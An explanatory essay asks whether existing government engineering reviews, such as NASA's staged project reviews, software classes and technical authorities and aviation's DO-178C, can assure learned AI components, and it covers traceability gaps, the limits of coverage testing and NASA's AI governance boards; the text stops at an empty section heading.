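# Do existing government assurance and engineering reviews suffice for governing AI?

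## What do government assurance and engineering reviews check?

Public bodies use government assurance and engineering reviews to decide whether an engineered system is fit to build and to use. Aviation authorities apply them to aircraft, NASA to spacecraft, defence ministries to weapons and nuclear regulators to power plants. In all these fields, the reviews now cover software as well as hardware. They were developed for systems whose engineers write down what the system must do, build it, and show other people evidence that it does it. Most of today's artificial intelligence instead learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes that behaviour down in advance. People therefore disagree about whether the existing procedures can govern AI or whether governments need new bodies and new methods.

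Assurance means the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system does what it should and nothing harmful. NASA's *Software Engineering Requirements* (2022) defines software assurance a little more narrowly, as systematic work to ensure that software and the process of producing it conform to requirements, standards and procedures. Conforming to requirements helps only if the requirements are good, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements (in NASA's shorthand, that "you built it right"), while validation checks that it serves its real purpose (that "you built the right thing").

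When the requirements are exact, verification can be defined precisely. Goodloe gives a definition in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. Let ψ describe the conditions at the start and φ describe what the system must bring about. Software S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ is true. Writing down φ therefore also defines what counts as a failure.

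These checks can fail to prevent a loss if the written requirements (φ) are incomplete. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, and investigators concluded that the most probable cause was a false landing signal. The landing legs jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew about the jolt, but the software's written requirements did not describe it, and the programmers did not allow for it. The standard defence against such losses is traceability, which means documenting the links between each requirement and the design, code and tests that fulfil it, so that reviewers can follow them in either direction.

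People also miss faults in their own work, or have reasons not to look for them. In independent verification and validation, people outside the development team's management and budget do the same checks. NASA has a separate facility for this, which it funds and manages apart from the projects being checked. The project manager has to give the reviewers the source code and development records, answer each issue they raise, and track it until it is closed.

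### One project from concept to launch

NASA is a good example because it publishes its review regime (the standards, staged reviews and approving officials it uses to accept or reject a system) in unusual detail. Under NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements* (2024), a life-cycle cost of $1.2 billion would put an imaginary robotic Moon lander in Category 2 of three. Category 1 is for projects that cost more than $2 billion, carry people or carry significant radioactive material. The category determines which official approves the project. For the lander, that is the head of the mission directorate, the headquarters division in charge of the project. For a Category 1 project, it is the NASA associate administrator, one level higher.

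The lander then passes through lettered phases separated by "key decision points". These are review gates, which the project may not pass until the responsible official accepts the evidence. NASA introduced them in response to criticism from Congress's auditors and other outside reviewers. According to NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a digest of an earlier edition of the rules for staff at one NASA centre, they were meant to force managers to decide consciously whether a project was ready to move on.

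Before the first gate, an independent team judges whether the mission concept is feasible. At the system requirements review in Phase A, reviewers check whether the lander's functional and performance requirements reflect the wider programme's needs and can be met. Another review in the same phase covers the overall architecture. Phase B ends with the preliminary design review, where reviewers check that the design complies with the requirements and that the technical plan, budget and schedule are complete and consistent with one another.

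The gate after that review matters most because it is where NASA commits to a cost and a date. For a project of this size, NASA makes that commitment to the White House budget office and Congress. The directorate normally has to budget for an estimated 70 percent chance of finishing within both the budget and the schedule, which is called a 70 percent joint confidence level.

In Phase C, the critical design review determines whether the design is mature enough to finish and fabricate, with adequate margins. A system integration review follows before assembly starts. In Phase D, the team assembles and tests the lander, and the operational readiness review covers the flight system and the ground systems that support it. A final readiness review covers everything needed for a safe launch. After launch, engineers check the spacecraft in orbit before the project enters its operations phase, and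 a risky manoeuvre such as the landing gets its own readiness review.

At NASA, the project manager and a standing review board share the work of each review from the requirements review to the operational readiness review. The board is a panel of independent experts bound by conflict-of-interest rules. NASA publishes entrance criteria for each review, which list what must exist before it starts, and exit criteria for closing it. The board judges the project on six criteria: fit with the agency's goals, management, technical approach, cost and schedule, other resources, and risk handling. Only one of the six is purely technical. A project can fail a review because its budget is unsound, but a sound budget and good management do not show that its software is safe.

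The board only advises. Its chair and the project manager brief the agency's management councils, the councils make recommendations, and one named official decides whether the project continues. A memorandum records the decision and its constraints, and everyone with a supporting responsibility signs it.

NASA also has technical authorities, whose job is to object. There are three lines of them, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Their authority comes from the NASA administrator, outside the project's chain of command, and their pay doesn't come from the project's funds. They sit on the project's control boards and must formally agree to any decision that leaves a risk to safety or mission success. If the risk is to human life, the people who will face it, or their representatives, must also consent.

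If a technical authority and the project manager cannot agree, either can raise a formal dissent. The dissenter puts the disagreement before managers at least two levels above the original decision, and can appeal as far as the administrator. A dissent is not a general veto, because the project manager may proceed "at risk" during the appeal, provided the next level of management knows about it. Managers must also concur in the appointment of their engineering authority.

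How independent these people are depends on how NASA is organised, and NASA has since reorganised. In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. Under the 2024 rules, the chief engineer leads the engineering line of technical authority and hears its appeals, while the associate administrator approves the largest projects. Those rules were set to expire on December 9, 2025, but if that division of duties still holds, one person now does both jobs, which fits poorly with a system of checks and balances. However, the mission directorates, which run the projects, now report to the administrator instead of Kshatriya, and NASA says the change protects autonomy in engineering decisions. Scott Pace, a former NASA official quoted in *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026), thought the new structure looked reasonable. The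 safety and medical authorities have their own chiefs.

### More harm, more checking

Nobody checks a payroll program as hard as a crewed spacecraft's guidance software. NASA's software engineering rules, known by their number as NPR 7150.2, sort software into six classes:

- Class A: systems for human space flight
- Class B: other spacecraft, and large aircraft
- Class C: mission support, other aircraft and major research facilities
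- Class D: basic science and engineering
- Class E: design concepts and early research
- Class F: business and office computing

The class determines which requirements apply. In Classes A to C, a project must maintain six kinds of traceability link, including those from requirements to design and from design to code. Class D requires only three, which do not include the links to design and code. Class A software must also come from an organisation with a higher certified level of process maturity than Class B requires.

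These classes reflect importance as much as danger, since they take into account the size of NASA's investment and how far people depend on the system. NASA therefore decides separately whether each component is safety-critical, using criteria in a companion document, NASA-STD-8739.8. That document covers the work of assurance and safety staff, while NPR 7150.2 covers the work of engineers. Safety-critical components must meet strict rules. For instance, no single software event may set off a hazard, and an operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software.

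A yes also means that NASA wants the tests to reach 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding form of structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a valve should open if pressure is low and either the crew commands it or a timer has run out. In the first test, pressure is low, the crew has given the command and there is no timer signal, so the valve opens. In the second, only the pressure changes, to high, and the valve stays shut. In the third, pressure is low again but there is no command, and the valve stays shut. The fourth adds the timer signal to the third, and the valve opens. These four tests, out of eight possible combinations, show each condition changing the result while the other two stay the same.

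Projects can get relief from many of these rules. NASA calls this tailoring and expects it, but the manager has to record the reason and the risk, and the technical authorities have to sign.

Civil aviation ties rigour to harm more directly. Engineers first assess how a function's failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and that assessment determines the assurance level of the software behind the function. The levels come from DO-178C, the guidelines manufacturers use to show regulators that airborne software is acceptable.

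| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft, with many deaths |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injury to a few people |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier crew workload, possibly with injuries |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience |
| E | No effect on safety |

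Software that can command an airliner's control surfaces is typically Level A and needs the same coverage testing as NASA's safety-critical code. The guidelines set no further requirements for Level E software.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The burden of making that argument falls on the developer or operator, who breaks the top claim into smaller claims and supports each with test results or analysis. The regulator then looks for flaws in the argument. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The format prescribes no method, so it suits technology for which no settled method exists. But people can also use it to argue for a conclusion they already hold. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force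 Nimrod and its crew of 14 in Afghanistan, found in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case.

An authority to operate is a senior US official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running an information system. The official knows which security controls are in place and accepts the remaining risk to the agency, individuals and the country. At NASA, the chief information officer signs the authorization for both office systems and spacecraft. The signature doesn't mean that the system's outputs are correct, which is a matter for verification and validation.

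### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Suppose the Moon lander needs to recognise dangerous ground. In supervised learning, the most common approach, engineers collect thousands of images and label each one safe or unsafe. They set up a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and give the parameters arbitrary starting values. An optimisation algorithm runs the images through the formula, compares the outputs with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The engineers choose the data and a few settings that control the process, but the algorithm sets the parameters, which determine what the network does. Goodloe summarises this as "the data is the algorithm". To find out how the network handles new images, engineers test it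 on examples that they kept out of the training.

Engineers can freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so that the version that flies is the one the reviewers approved. A component that keeps learning in service drifts away from the approved version. Goodloe puts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, in this second group. But developers often do the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the result, so reviewers need to know whether the parameters can change after approval, whichever technique was used.

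The lander's hazard detector is a single-purpose classifier that takes in one kind of image and gives one of two answers. Engineers can specify its operating domain, the conditions under which it is meant and approved to work, by camera, altitude and sun angle. A large language model, the best-known type of general-purpose model, is trained on an enormous amount of text and then trained further to follow instructions, and users type in the tasks they want it to do. NASA suggests that its staff use generative AI to draft tailoring requests, outlines of plans for independent checking, and checklists for milestone reviews, with qualified people approving every draft. The model's developer may not have had any of these tasks in mind. Such a model has no short list of possible answers to test against, and its operating domain has no obvious limits.

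An agent is usually such a model placed in a loop with tools. The model produces an action, such as a command to run or a message to send. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which produces the next action, until the task is done or something stops it. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. The same frozen model may be harmless when it can only read files and dangerous when it can administer a network, so a reviewer who examines only the model would miss much of the system.

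### Three questions in one

Whether existing regimes suffice for AI is three separate questions, and people who argue about it often answer one and assume the other two are settled.

One question is whether competent people applying these reviews to a learned system could tell a safe one from an unsafe one. Goodloe thinks established methods can be adapted when engineers can write down precisely what the component must do, as they can for aircraft collision avoidance. When the only specification is a set of examples, he considers the problem open research.

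Another question is whether anyone has the authority to halt a project. NASA can halt its own lander at any review gate, but its software rules apply to contractors and grant recipients only as far as the contract or agreement provides. A company that trains a model and sells it to the public does not have to go before a NASA board.

The last is capacity, meaning whether the body with the authority has the staff, skills and access to use it. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, NASA lost 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total, and 25 of 36 projects have reported effects from the loss. In February 2026, NASA's administrator announced plans to resume hiring and fill skill gaps. The software rules at NASA have been in force since 2022 and still require as much checking as they did before the staff losses.

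## Why put AI through the reviews that already exist?

An agency short of reviewers has a practical reason not to build a second set of reviews for AI. But people at NASA argued for using existing reviews well before the agency lost those staff, and more for engineering reasons than because of staffing. *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLarney, Gawdiak and colleagues, 2021) set out initial guidelines requested by NASA's chief information officer, and called for teams to apply the new principles in their existing software and project reviews "rather than creating additional processes". This case is easier to make inside government than the similar case for leaving private companies' AI to their existing regulators, because NASA already has the authority to stop its own projects.

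Much of the framework is ordinary assurance, though some of its principles concern fairness and privacy. Teams must verify, validate and document their AI, and follow the same software engineering rules as other teams (NPR 7150.2). Anyone who wants to use a new AI tool must get a security approval for it, like the one for commercial software.

McLarney and colleagues did not think the old reviews were enough by themselves, though. They asked for an advisory body to take part in them and to "provide a new AI review function as needed". It would have more than twenty kinds of member, including a statistician, a software engineer, a philosopher, a librarian and a union representative, with some from outside NASA. They also asked for three things that NASA's project reviews did not already supply: a registry of every AI capability, certification of the data that operational systems learn from,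 and a review of each deployed system every year or so to look for drift. Drift is a change in the inputs, or in their relation to the right output, that makes a model less accurate over time. They proposed adding these new checks to the old reviews, so citing them to show that AI needs nothing new leaves out part of their proposal.

In May 2022, about twenty NASA specialists tried out a commercial scheme for scoring the ethical quality of AI systems. According to *Event Report for The Ethical Artificial Intelligence Quantification Workshop* (McLarney, Bailey and colleagues, 2022), experienced AI practitioners were curious about the scheme, but less so than newcomers, because they had been using their own quality controls for years.

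Two years later, an interviewer asked David Salvagnini, NASA's first chief AI officer, how far the agency's existing policies could vet AI tools. He said in Aerospace America's *David Salvagnini, NASA’s chief AI officer* that any new technology on a spacecraft or aircraft goes through rigorous testing in the systems engineering life cycle, and "that's unchanged". He named some exceptions, saying NASA still had to work out how to assess AI as a security risk, test it, make it transparent and check that a model had not drifted.

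Salvagnini called these "nuanced differences", which seems too mild, because testing a learned component and understanding its outputs would be a large part of reviewing it. He was more worried about software that never goes through an engineering review, such as an office tool whose vendor adds AI features in an update. NASA would then have to decide whether to trust the vendor's own checks.

In September 2024, NASA (2024) made the same position official in a compliance plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. NASA would keep its engineering processes, technical authorities and authority-to-operate decisions as the foundation, and add AI considerations to them. NASA still held this position after a change of president. In a podcast that NASA (2026) released in May, Kevin Murphy, the acting chief AI officer,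 said the agency applies its verification and validation to "everything, including AI systems".

### A rover goes through the gates

Salvagnini's example of AI in a mission was the navigation of the Perseverance rover on Mars. In an imaginary successor, a neural network that NASA froze before launch labels every patch of ground in each camera image as firm or dangerous. A second program, which engineers wrote by hand, plans a route across the firm patches.

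A wrong label does no harm by itself. Suppose the network labels soft sand as firm. The rover gets stuck only if the planner sends it there, the wheels keep turning after they begin to slip, and nobody on Earth has marked the area as off limits. People who favour reuse therefore argue that reviewers should examine the whole system in use, since that is where harm comes from. The board at NASA's preliminary design review does this, and could ask for a slip sensor that stops the wheels whatever label the network gives. A panel that examined only the network would see its error rate but have little idea how much harm an error could do. McLarney and colleagues likewise wanted engineers to monitor an AI system's behaviour at every level, from the subsystem to the set of systems it works with.

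The strength of this argument depends on the other safeguards. If the slip sensor reacts only after the wheels have sunk, the network is the rover's only protection against soft sand, and the board again has to ask how often the network's labels are right.

Another argument is that existing rules already match the amount of checking to the possible damage. NASA would put the rover's navigation software in Class B, with that of other robotic spacecraft. The same frozen network would probably fall into Class D if a geologist used it to sort old photographs. It would be in Class A if it steered a rover with astronauts aboard. A rule for "AI" in general would have to treat all three uses alike or rebuild this scale. Murphy described a similar scale for AI, in which research prototypes are largely exempt from extra tests and uses that affect safety, rights or significant resources get more.

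The scale sets how much evidence engineers must produce, but someone still has to decide what counts as good evidence for a neural network. McLarney and colleagues wanted minimum performance grades for learning systems, matched to how critical each system is, but they set no numbers. Someone also has to place the system on the scale. Under the 2024 plan, leaders and experts in the organisation that uses the AI first judge whether that use affects safety or rights. The chief AI officer's team checks their answers, so a good deal depends on that team noticing when a project has underrated its system.

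Reusing existing reviews also means the rover is reviewed by NASA's technical authorities, who are hard to pressure. A new AI board would need years to gain that standing, and the advisory group that McLarney and colleagues proposed had none of the technical authorities' powers. But independence won't help if no reviewer knows what to ask about the AI. An engineer who has spent a career on flight software may not know to ask whether the training images included sand at a low sun angle. Adding AI specialists to the existing reviews is a sensible solution, provided the agency has enough of them.

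Accountability is similar. At the rover's gates one named official makes the decision and signs for it, and Salvagnini told staff that the person who uses an AI is accountable for the result. Murphy said in 2026 that NASA doesn't really have AI making decisions at this time, and recommended keeping a human in the loop for the most consequential decisions. That is hard to reconcile with his account, in the same conversation, of Perseverance avoiding obstacles and planning its own route for hundreds of metres. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so people can set the destination and the limits but can't approve each turn. They can still hold someone responsible afterwards. McLarney and colleagues wanted logs that would let investigators trace an AI's decisions after an accident. From the rover's logs, investigators could learn which label the network gave the sand, but perhaps not why,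 and under the framework a "best-effort" explanation may have to suffice.

A separate AI track would also need a defined scope. Reviewing only the network would miss the planner that turns its labels into movement, while reviewing the whole navigation system would repeat much of the preliminary design review. Either way, the reviewers would need a definition of AI, and NASA has had trouble agreeing on one. The 2021 framework defines it as "any computerized capability to perceive, reason, learn, and act". Read strictly, that excludes the rover's network, which stopped learning before launch. Yet the framework covers simple office automation, which it acknowledges may not be intelligent at all. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2023) later told the agency to harmonise the definitions in its documents.

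The number of AI systems NASA reports depends heavily on what it chooses to count. The agency disclosed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in its next inventory, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. A NASA spokeswoman said actual use had not changed much, and that the new list included research and development projects the agency hadn't reported before. A separate AI review based on the earlier list would have left out hundreds of projects.

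Reuse doesn't remove the definition problem. If NASA wants an AI registry, or a drift check only for learned components, someone still has to decide what each one covers. But a mistake does less harm under reuse. If NASA wrongly leaves the rover's network off the registry, the rover still has to pass its design reviews, whereas under a separate track the same mistake could leave the network unexamined. I find this a better reason for reuse than the saving in paperwork.

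The remaining argument is about speed. McLarney and colleagues warned against "crushing a given solution with inappropriate levels of overhead", and wanted their advisory body to accelerate AI work as well as guide it. Launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, so if the rover team misses one while waiting for an extra signature, it loses about two years.

Existing procedures can also be slow. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) compared about 20 agencies' compliance plans. The Department of Energy complained that its staff could not get the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. The Department of Transportation listed its security and compliance processes among the things that "create friction". Reusing existing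 reviews would keep this kind of procedure. The time spent on an extra review is also not wasted if it finds a problem.

Supporters can also point to NASA's experience. When the agency appointed Salvagnini, then-administrator Bill Nelson said it had "safely used" AI for decades. But Murphy's account of that history includes the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, whose rules people wrote by hand. Reviewers could read those rules and trace them to requirements, as they could with other software. A good record with such systems is therefore weak evidence that the same reviews will work for the rover's network.

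### The boards that followed

OMB required NASA to have an AI governance board, so NASA could not choose to rely only on its existing reviews. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 required major agencies to set up these boards. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept the boards. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, and the largest had 90 days to convene a board, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. OMB also set minimum risk management practices for "high-impact AI", which is AI that could have significant effects when an agency deploys it. If an agency can't reduce the risk properly, it must stop using the system.

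NASA responded to the first memorandum by creating an AI Strategy Board of senior leaders and an AI Strategic Working Group to advise it. NASA tied both to its existing structure. Under the charter it adopted in January 2025 (NASA, 2025), the board includes the heads of the mission directorates and all three lines of technical authority. The deputy administrator chairs the board and makes every decision alone, with the other members as advisers, much as a single official decides at a project gate.

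The board mostly handles policy. It approves the AI strategy and the annual inventory, and it reviews risk assessments and the procedures for waivers, which excuse a project from one of the required practices. Under its charter, the board plans to meet quarterly and has no review gate of its own, so the rover team would face the same gates as before. The new bodies matter more when something goes wrong. If the team needed a waiver, one group would write it, a separate group would review it, and the chief AI officer would decide on it with officials such as the chief engineer. Under NASA's 2024 plan, an order to stop using a non-compliant system is a last resort, and staff can escalate it to the deputy administrator.

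The public evidence of activity is stronger for the working group than for the board. According to NASA's *AI Inventory* page, the agency asked the working group for input to its 2026 submission, and Murphy described the group in May as a community whose members share good practice and identify common problems. The board's charter runs until January 2029, with a review due halfway through, in early 2027. In *Project Management and AI*, Salvagnini (2025) told project managers that September about a "federated framework" for steering AI decisions, but his slides did not mention the board.

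NASA has also fallen behind on its AI paperwork. It had promised an AI strategy by March 2025, and Salvagnini's slides included an outline of one. Agencies were supposed to publish AI plans and strategies by the end of that September, but when FedScoop looked for them, NASA was among the agencies that had not produced both. NASA mentioned the government shutdown in its reply. By May 2026 Murphy was acting chief AI officer, but his primary job was still managing data for the science directorate. He said people across the agency had submitted more than 600 examples of AI use. That is a lot for a part-time official to oversee, even with a team, and it makes NASA more dependent on the engineers and reviewers inside each project.

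The National Archives, which is too small to be required to have a board, went further in reusing existing bodies. Shakir (2025), in *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, gave the job "initially" to the agency's Enterprise Architecture Governance Board, which already brought together technical, policy, legal and business staff. That board must now also write AI policies and assess risks, and the agency may create a dedicated AI board as its programme matures. The National Endowment for the Humanities instead announced a new review board for AI use in *NEH Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Stewart, 2025), although it had made its acting chief information officer its acting chief AI officer.

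The Archives' arrangement hasn't had a hard test. Shakir reported no high-impact uses and expected few. The agency's projects include a better search tool for its website and a planned pilot to find and redact records that people request under the Freedom of Information Act. Its written rule for non-compliant AI is stricter than NASA's. Staff must halt the system immediately and may not restart it until they have fixed and revalidated it. But a search tool is much easier to switch off than the navigation software of a rover already on Mars.

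## Which assumptions of software assurance fail for learned components?

Reusing existing reviews makes sense only if engineers can supply the kind of evidence those reviews depend on. In civil aviation, for example, the DO-178C guidelines for airborne software set out this evidence as a chain. Developers start with what the aircraft needs, write requirements in increasing detail, write code from the most detailed ones and test the result. A neural network breaks some of the links in this chain, but not all.

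An ordinary program shows how the chain from requirements to code should work. Suppose the system requirement is that an aircraft must brake by itself if it is about to taxi onto a runway without permission. The high-level requirement for the software is to command the brakes whenever an aircraft without clearance from the controller approaches a holding line, where it has to wait. The low-level requirement, which is exact enough to program from, is to turn on the brakes if the line is less than 10 metres ahead, the aircraft is moving and the clearance flag is off. A programmer writes this as a single line of code, and testers check the code against both the high-level and low-level requirements.

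Reviewers can also follow the traceability links from each line of code back to a requirement, which shows that the software does nothing beyond what was required.

### Where the chain breaks

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel compared the standard's objectives with what a frozen neural network can offer in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021). They then tried out their conclusions on a network that finds airport signs in pictures from a taxiing aircraft's camera (*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, 2022). They trained and tested this network, but the product is hypothetical and they chose the numbers in its system requirements arbitrarily.

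The written requirements look normal. In clear visibility, the system must recognise airport signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, with at least 95 percent precision. The requirements also refer to the US aviation authority's standard for these signs, but they don't specify which patterns of pixels count as a sign. The training images do that, so the researchers treated the images as part of the high-level requirements and had colleagues review them as they would review text.

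The braking rule covers every distance under 10 metres, including distances nobody tested. The 500 labelled images cover only the scenes they show. Training determines what the network does in any other scene, and a reviewer can't check that by reading the labels. The dataset is therefore only a partial requirement, even if every label is correct.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) points out that if a network must recognise an object 98 percent of the time, engineers still have to show that the other 2 percent won't compromise safety. Aviation does accept percentages elsewhere. For one use of satellite navigation, the position must be accurate to within 0.124 nautical miles 95 percent of the time. But engineers know a good deal about what makes a satellite fix worse, such as the geometry of the satellites. They don't have similar knowledge of what makes a network that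 detects airport signs fail, and its misses could all happen at one airport at dusk.

The detector's 95 percent requirement shows how easily a written requirement can leave out a type of error. The researchers defined precision as correct detections divided by real signs. Most engineers call that recall, and it does not count false alarms. The researchers tested for false alarms separately, on images of other objects with writing on them, but a network could still meet the 95 percent figure on the ordinary images while reporting signs that were not there.

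Traceability breaks down much more severely at the low-level requirements. Below the sentence about 75 metres, engineers have only the network's parameters, which an algorithm set. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that tracing those values to particular functions is practically impossible, and conclude that the traceability objectives are "not achievable for an ML model". No one can identify the parameters that implement the 20-degree limit, or show that a given parameter serves any requirement.

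They get around this by treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. The network describes the arithmetic precisely enough that a programmer can write code from it without asking any questions, but a reviewer can't read it and judge whether it agrees with the requirements above it. Luettig and colleagues place the data at this level instead. Researchers disagree about which document is the requirement, which is a sign that the old categories fit poorly.

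DO-178C also has a category for files of settings that change what a program does without changing its code, which seems to cover a network's parameters. Developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file's contents. This is possible for a short configuration table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

Of the assumptions that software assurance makes, those about code hold best for learned components. In *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a NASA study of gaps in software assurance, Schumann and He (2020) note that the program that runs a frozen network is very simple. Unlike many planning and search programs, it needs no dynamic memory and has a known maximum running time. All of the component's "knowledge" is in the parameters. Engineers must still check that the network gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer as on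 the machine that trained it, which they can do by running it on both with the same inputs.

Retesting after a fix needs more care with a network than with ordinary software. When a test finds a bug in ordinary software, the programmer fixes it and runs the test again. The sign researchers did something similar when their network did worse on the test images than on the validation images they had used during development. They studied the failures, corrected faulty labels, added training images and tested again until it passed. With a network, each round makes the test set less independent, because the developers are choosing the training data with those test images in mind. A pass on the fifth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, unless the developers use new test images.

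### Full coverage of very little

Engineers use structural coverage to look for functions that nobody asked for. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and see which parts of the code never ran. An unexecuted line means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

The braking rule has three conditions: the line is near, the aircraft is moving, and there is no clearance. It needs only four tests for modified condition/decision coverage, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests out of 1,024 possible combinations.

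Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that releases the brakes when a maintenance switch is on. The switch isn't in the requirements, so no test turns it on. The coverage report will list the shortcut's code as never run, and a reviewer will ask what it is for.

A simple neural network gives the reviewer no such clue. For each neuron, the same few lines of code multiply the inputs by their weights, add up the results and output zero if the sum is negative. That check is the only decision. Almost any image produces both negative and positive sums, so a single image can run every line and take the decision both ways, which is full coverage even by the strictest of the standard's measures. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the detector useless, but the same image would still give full coverage.

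*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in each network. Developers can therefore meet the coverage objective for a network, but doing so gives a reviewer almost no information. This is arguably worse than failing the objective, because a failure at least prompts someone to ask for other evidence.

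A learned component can still contain unintended functions. The sign detector might have learned to report a sign whenever an image contains a red lorry. No line of code corresponds to that behaviour, which is spread over parameters that also serve intended functions. The researchers' images of other objects with writing on them might reveal it, but only if someone thought to include a lorry.

The aviation industry recognised these problems early. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) says that DO-178C and its companion standards were meant to apply to any technology, but were written when machine learning was far less mature. In April 2021 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a "statement of concerns", *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988).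 The committee compared existing software, hardware and system standards with the way engineers develop machine learning.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the committee's concerns. These include requirements that exist only as data, gaps in training data, unintended behaviour that conventional tests are less likely to find, and the difficulty of connecting a component with probabilistic performance to deterministic ones. The committee concluded that traditional methods were not sufficient on their own and went on to draft a standard to supplement them.

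### Counting neurons instead of lines

If lines of code are the wrong thing to count, perhaps testers should count neurons. Pei and colleagues proposed this in 2017. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold at least once ÷ all neurons

Measuring the share of neurons that tests activate looked promising, because ten inputs that covered all the code never activated more than 34 percent of the neurons. In three image-recognition networks, they activated 1.5 percent or less. Pei and colleagues also used the measure to help generate new test inputs, and found thousands of errors.

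One weakness of neuron coverage was visible from its definition, because the result depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons and a single input. With the threshold at 0, four neurons count as active and coverage is 67 percent. With the same network and input but a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron counts as active and coverage is 17 percent.

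Other researchers proposed finer measures. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others imitate modified condition/decision coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one in which testers look for cases where a sign change in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that reports several of these measures together and tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which is used in autonomy research (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

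By then there was good reason to doubt that a higher coverage score meant a better set of tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage testing had probably found errors because testers were searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. They raised neuron coverage and checked whether the tests exposed more failures. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive relationship, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the test images less realistic. The researchers do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, but it was a poor target for testers here. The study measured success by adversarial examples, which are not the failures an airline would worry about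 most.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) examined whether high-coverage tests help developers repair a network. They retrained networks on test images that raised coverage and on images that did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks.

A more sophisticated measure from 2023 scores a set of tests by how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, which gives a score of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the score to 62.5, although the larger set has tested everything the smaller one did. The measure's inventors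 had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when they have done enough.

The results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on models built on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Inputs that made a model fail added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs that were merely noisy. The measures were much better at showing whether a set of tests was varied, giving the right answer in 26 of 33 cases for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. Another measure, "surprise coverage", has done better at finding errors. It compares the network's internal response to each test with its responses to the training data, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for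 Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it correlates with error detection.

Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code coverage does not reliably predict how many bugs a set of tests will find either. Its main value in certification is that an unexecuted line leads a reviewer to a missing requirement or an unwanted function. Engineers can't use an inactive neuron this way because no requirement specifies what the neuron is for, so they can't tell whether to write a new test, add a requirement or remove it. A neuron measure that predicted errors perfectly would be useful to testers, but it would still not help reviewers find missing requirements or unwanted functions.

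### One sign detector at three levels

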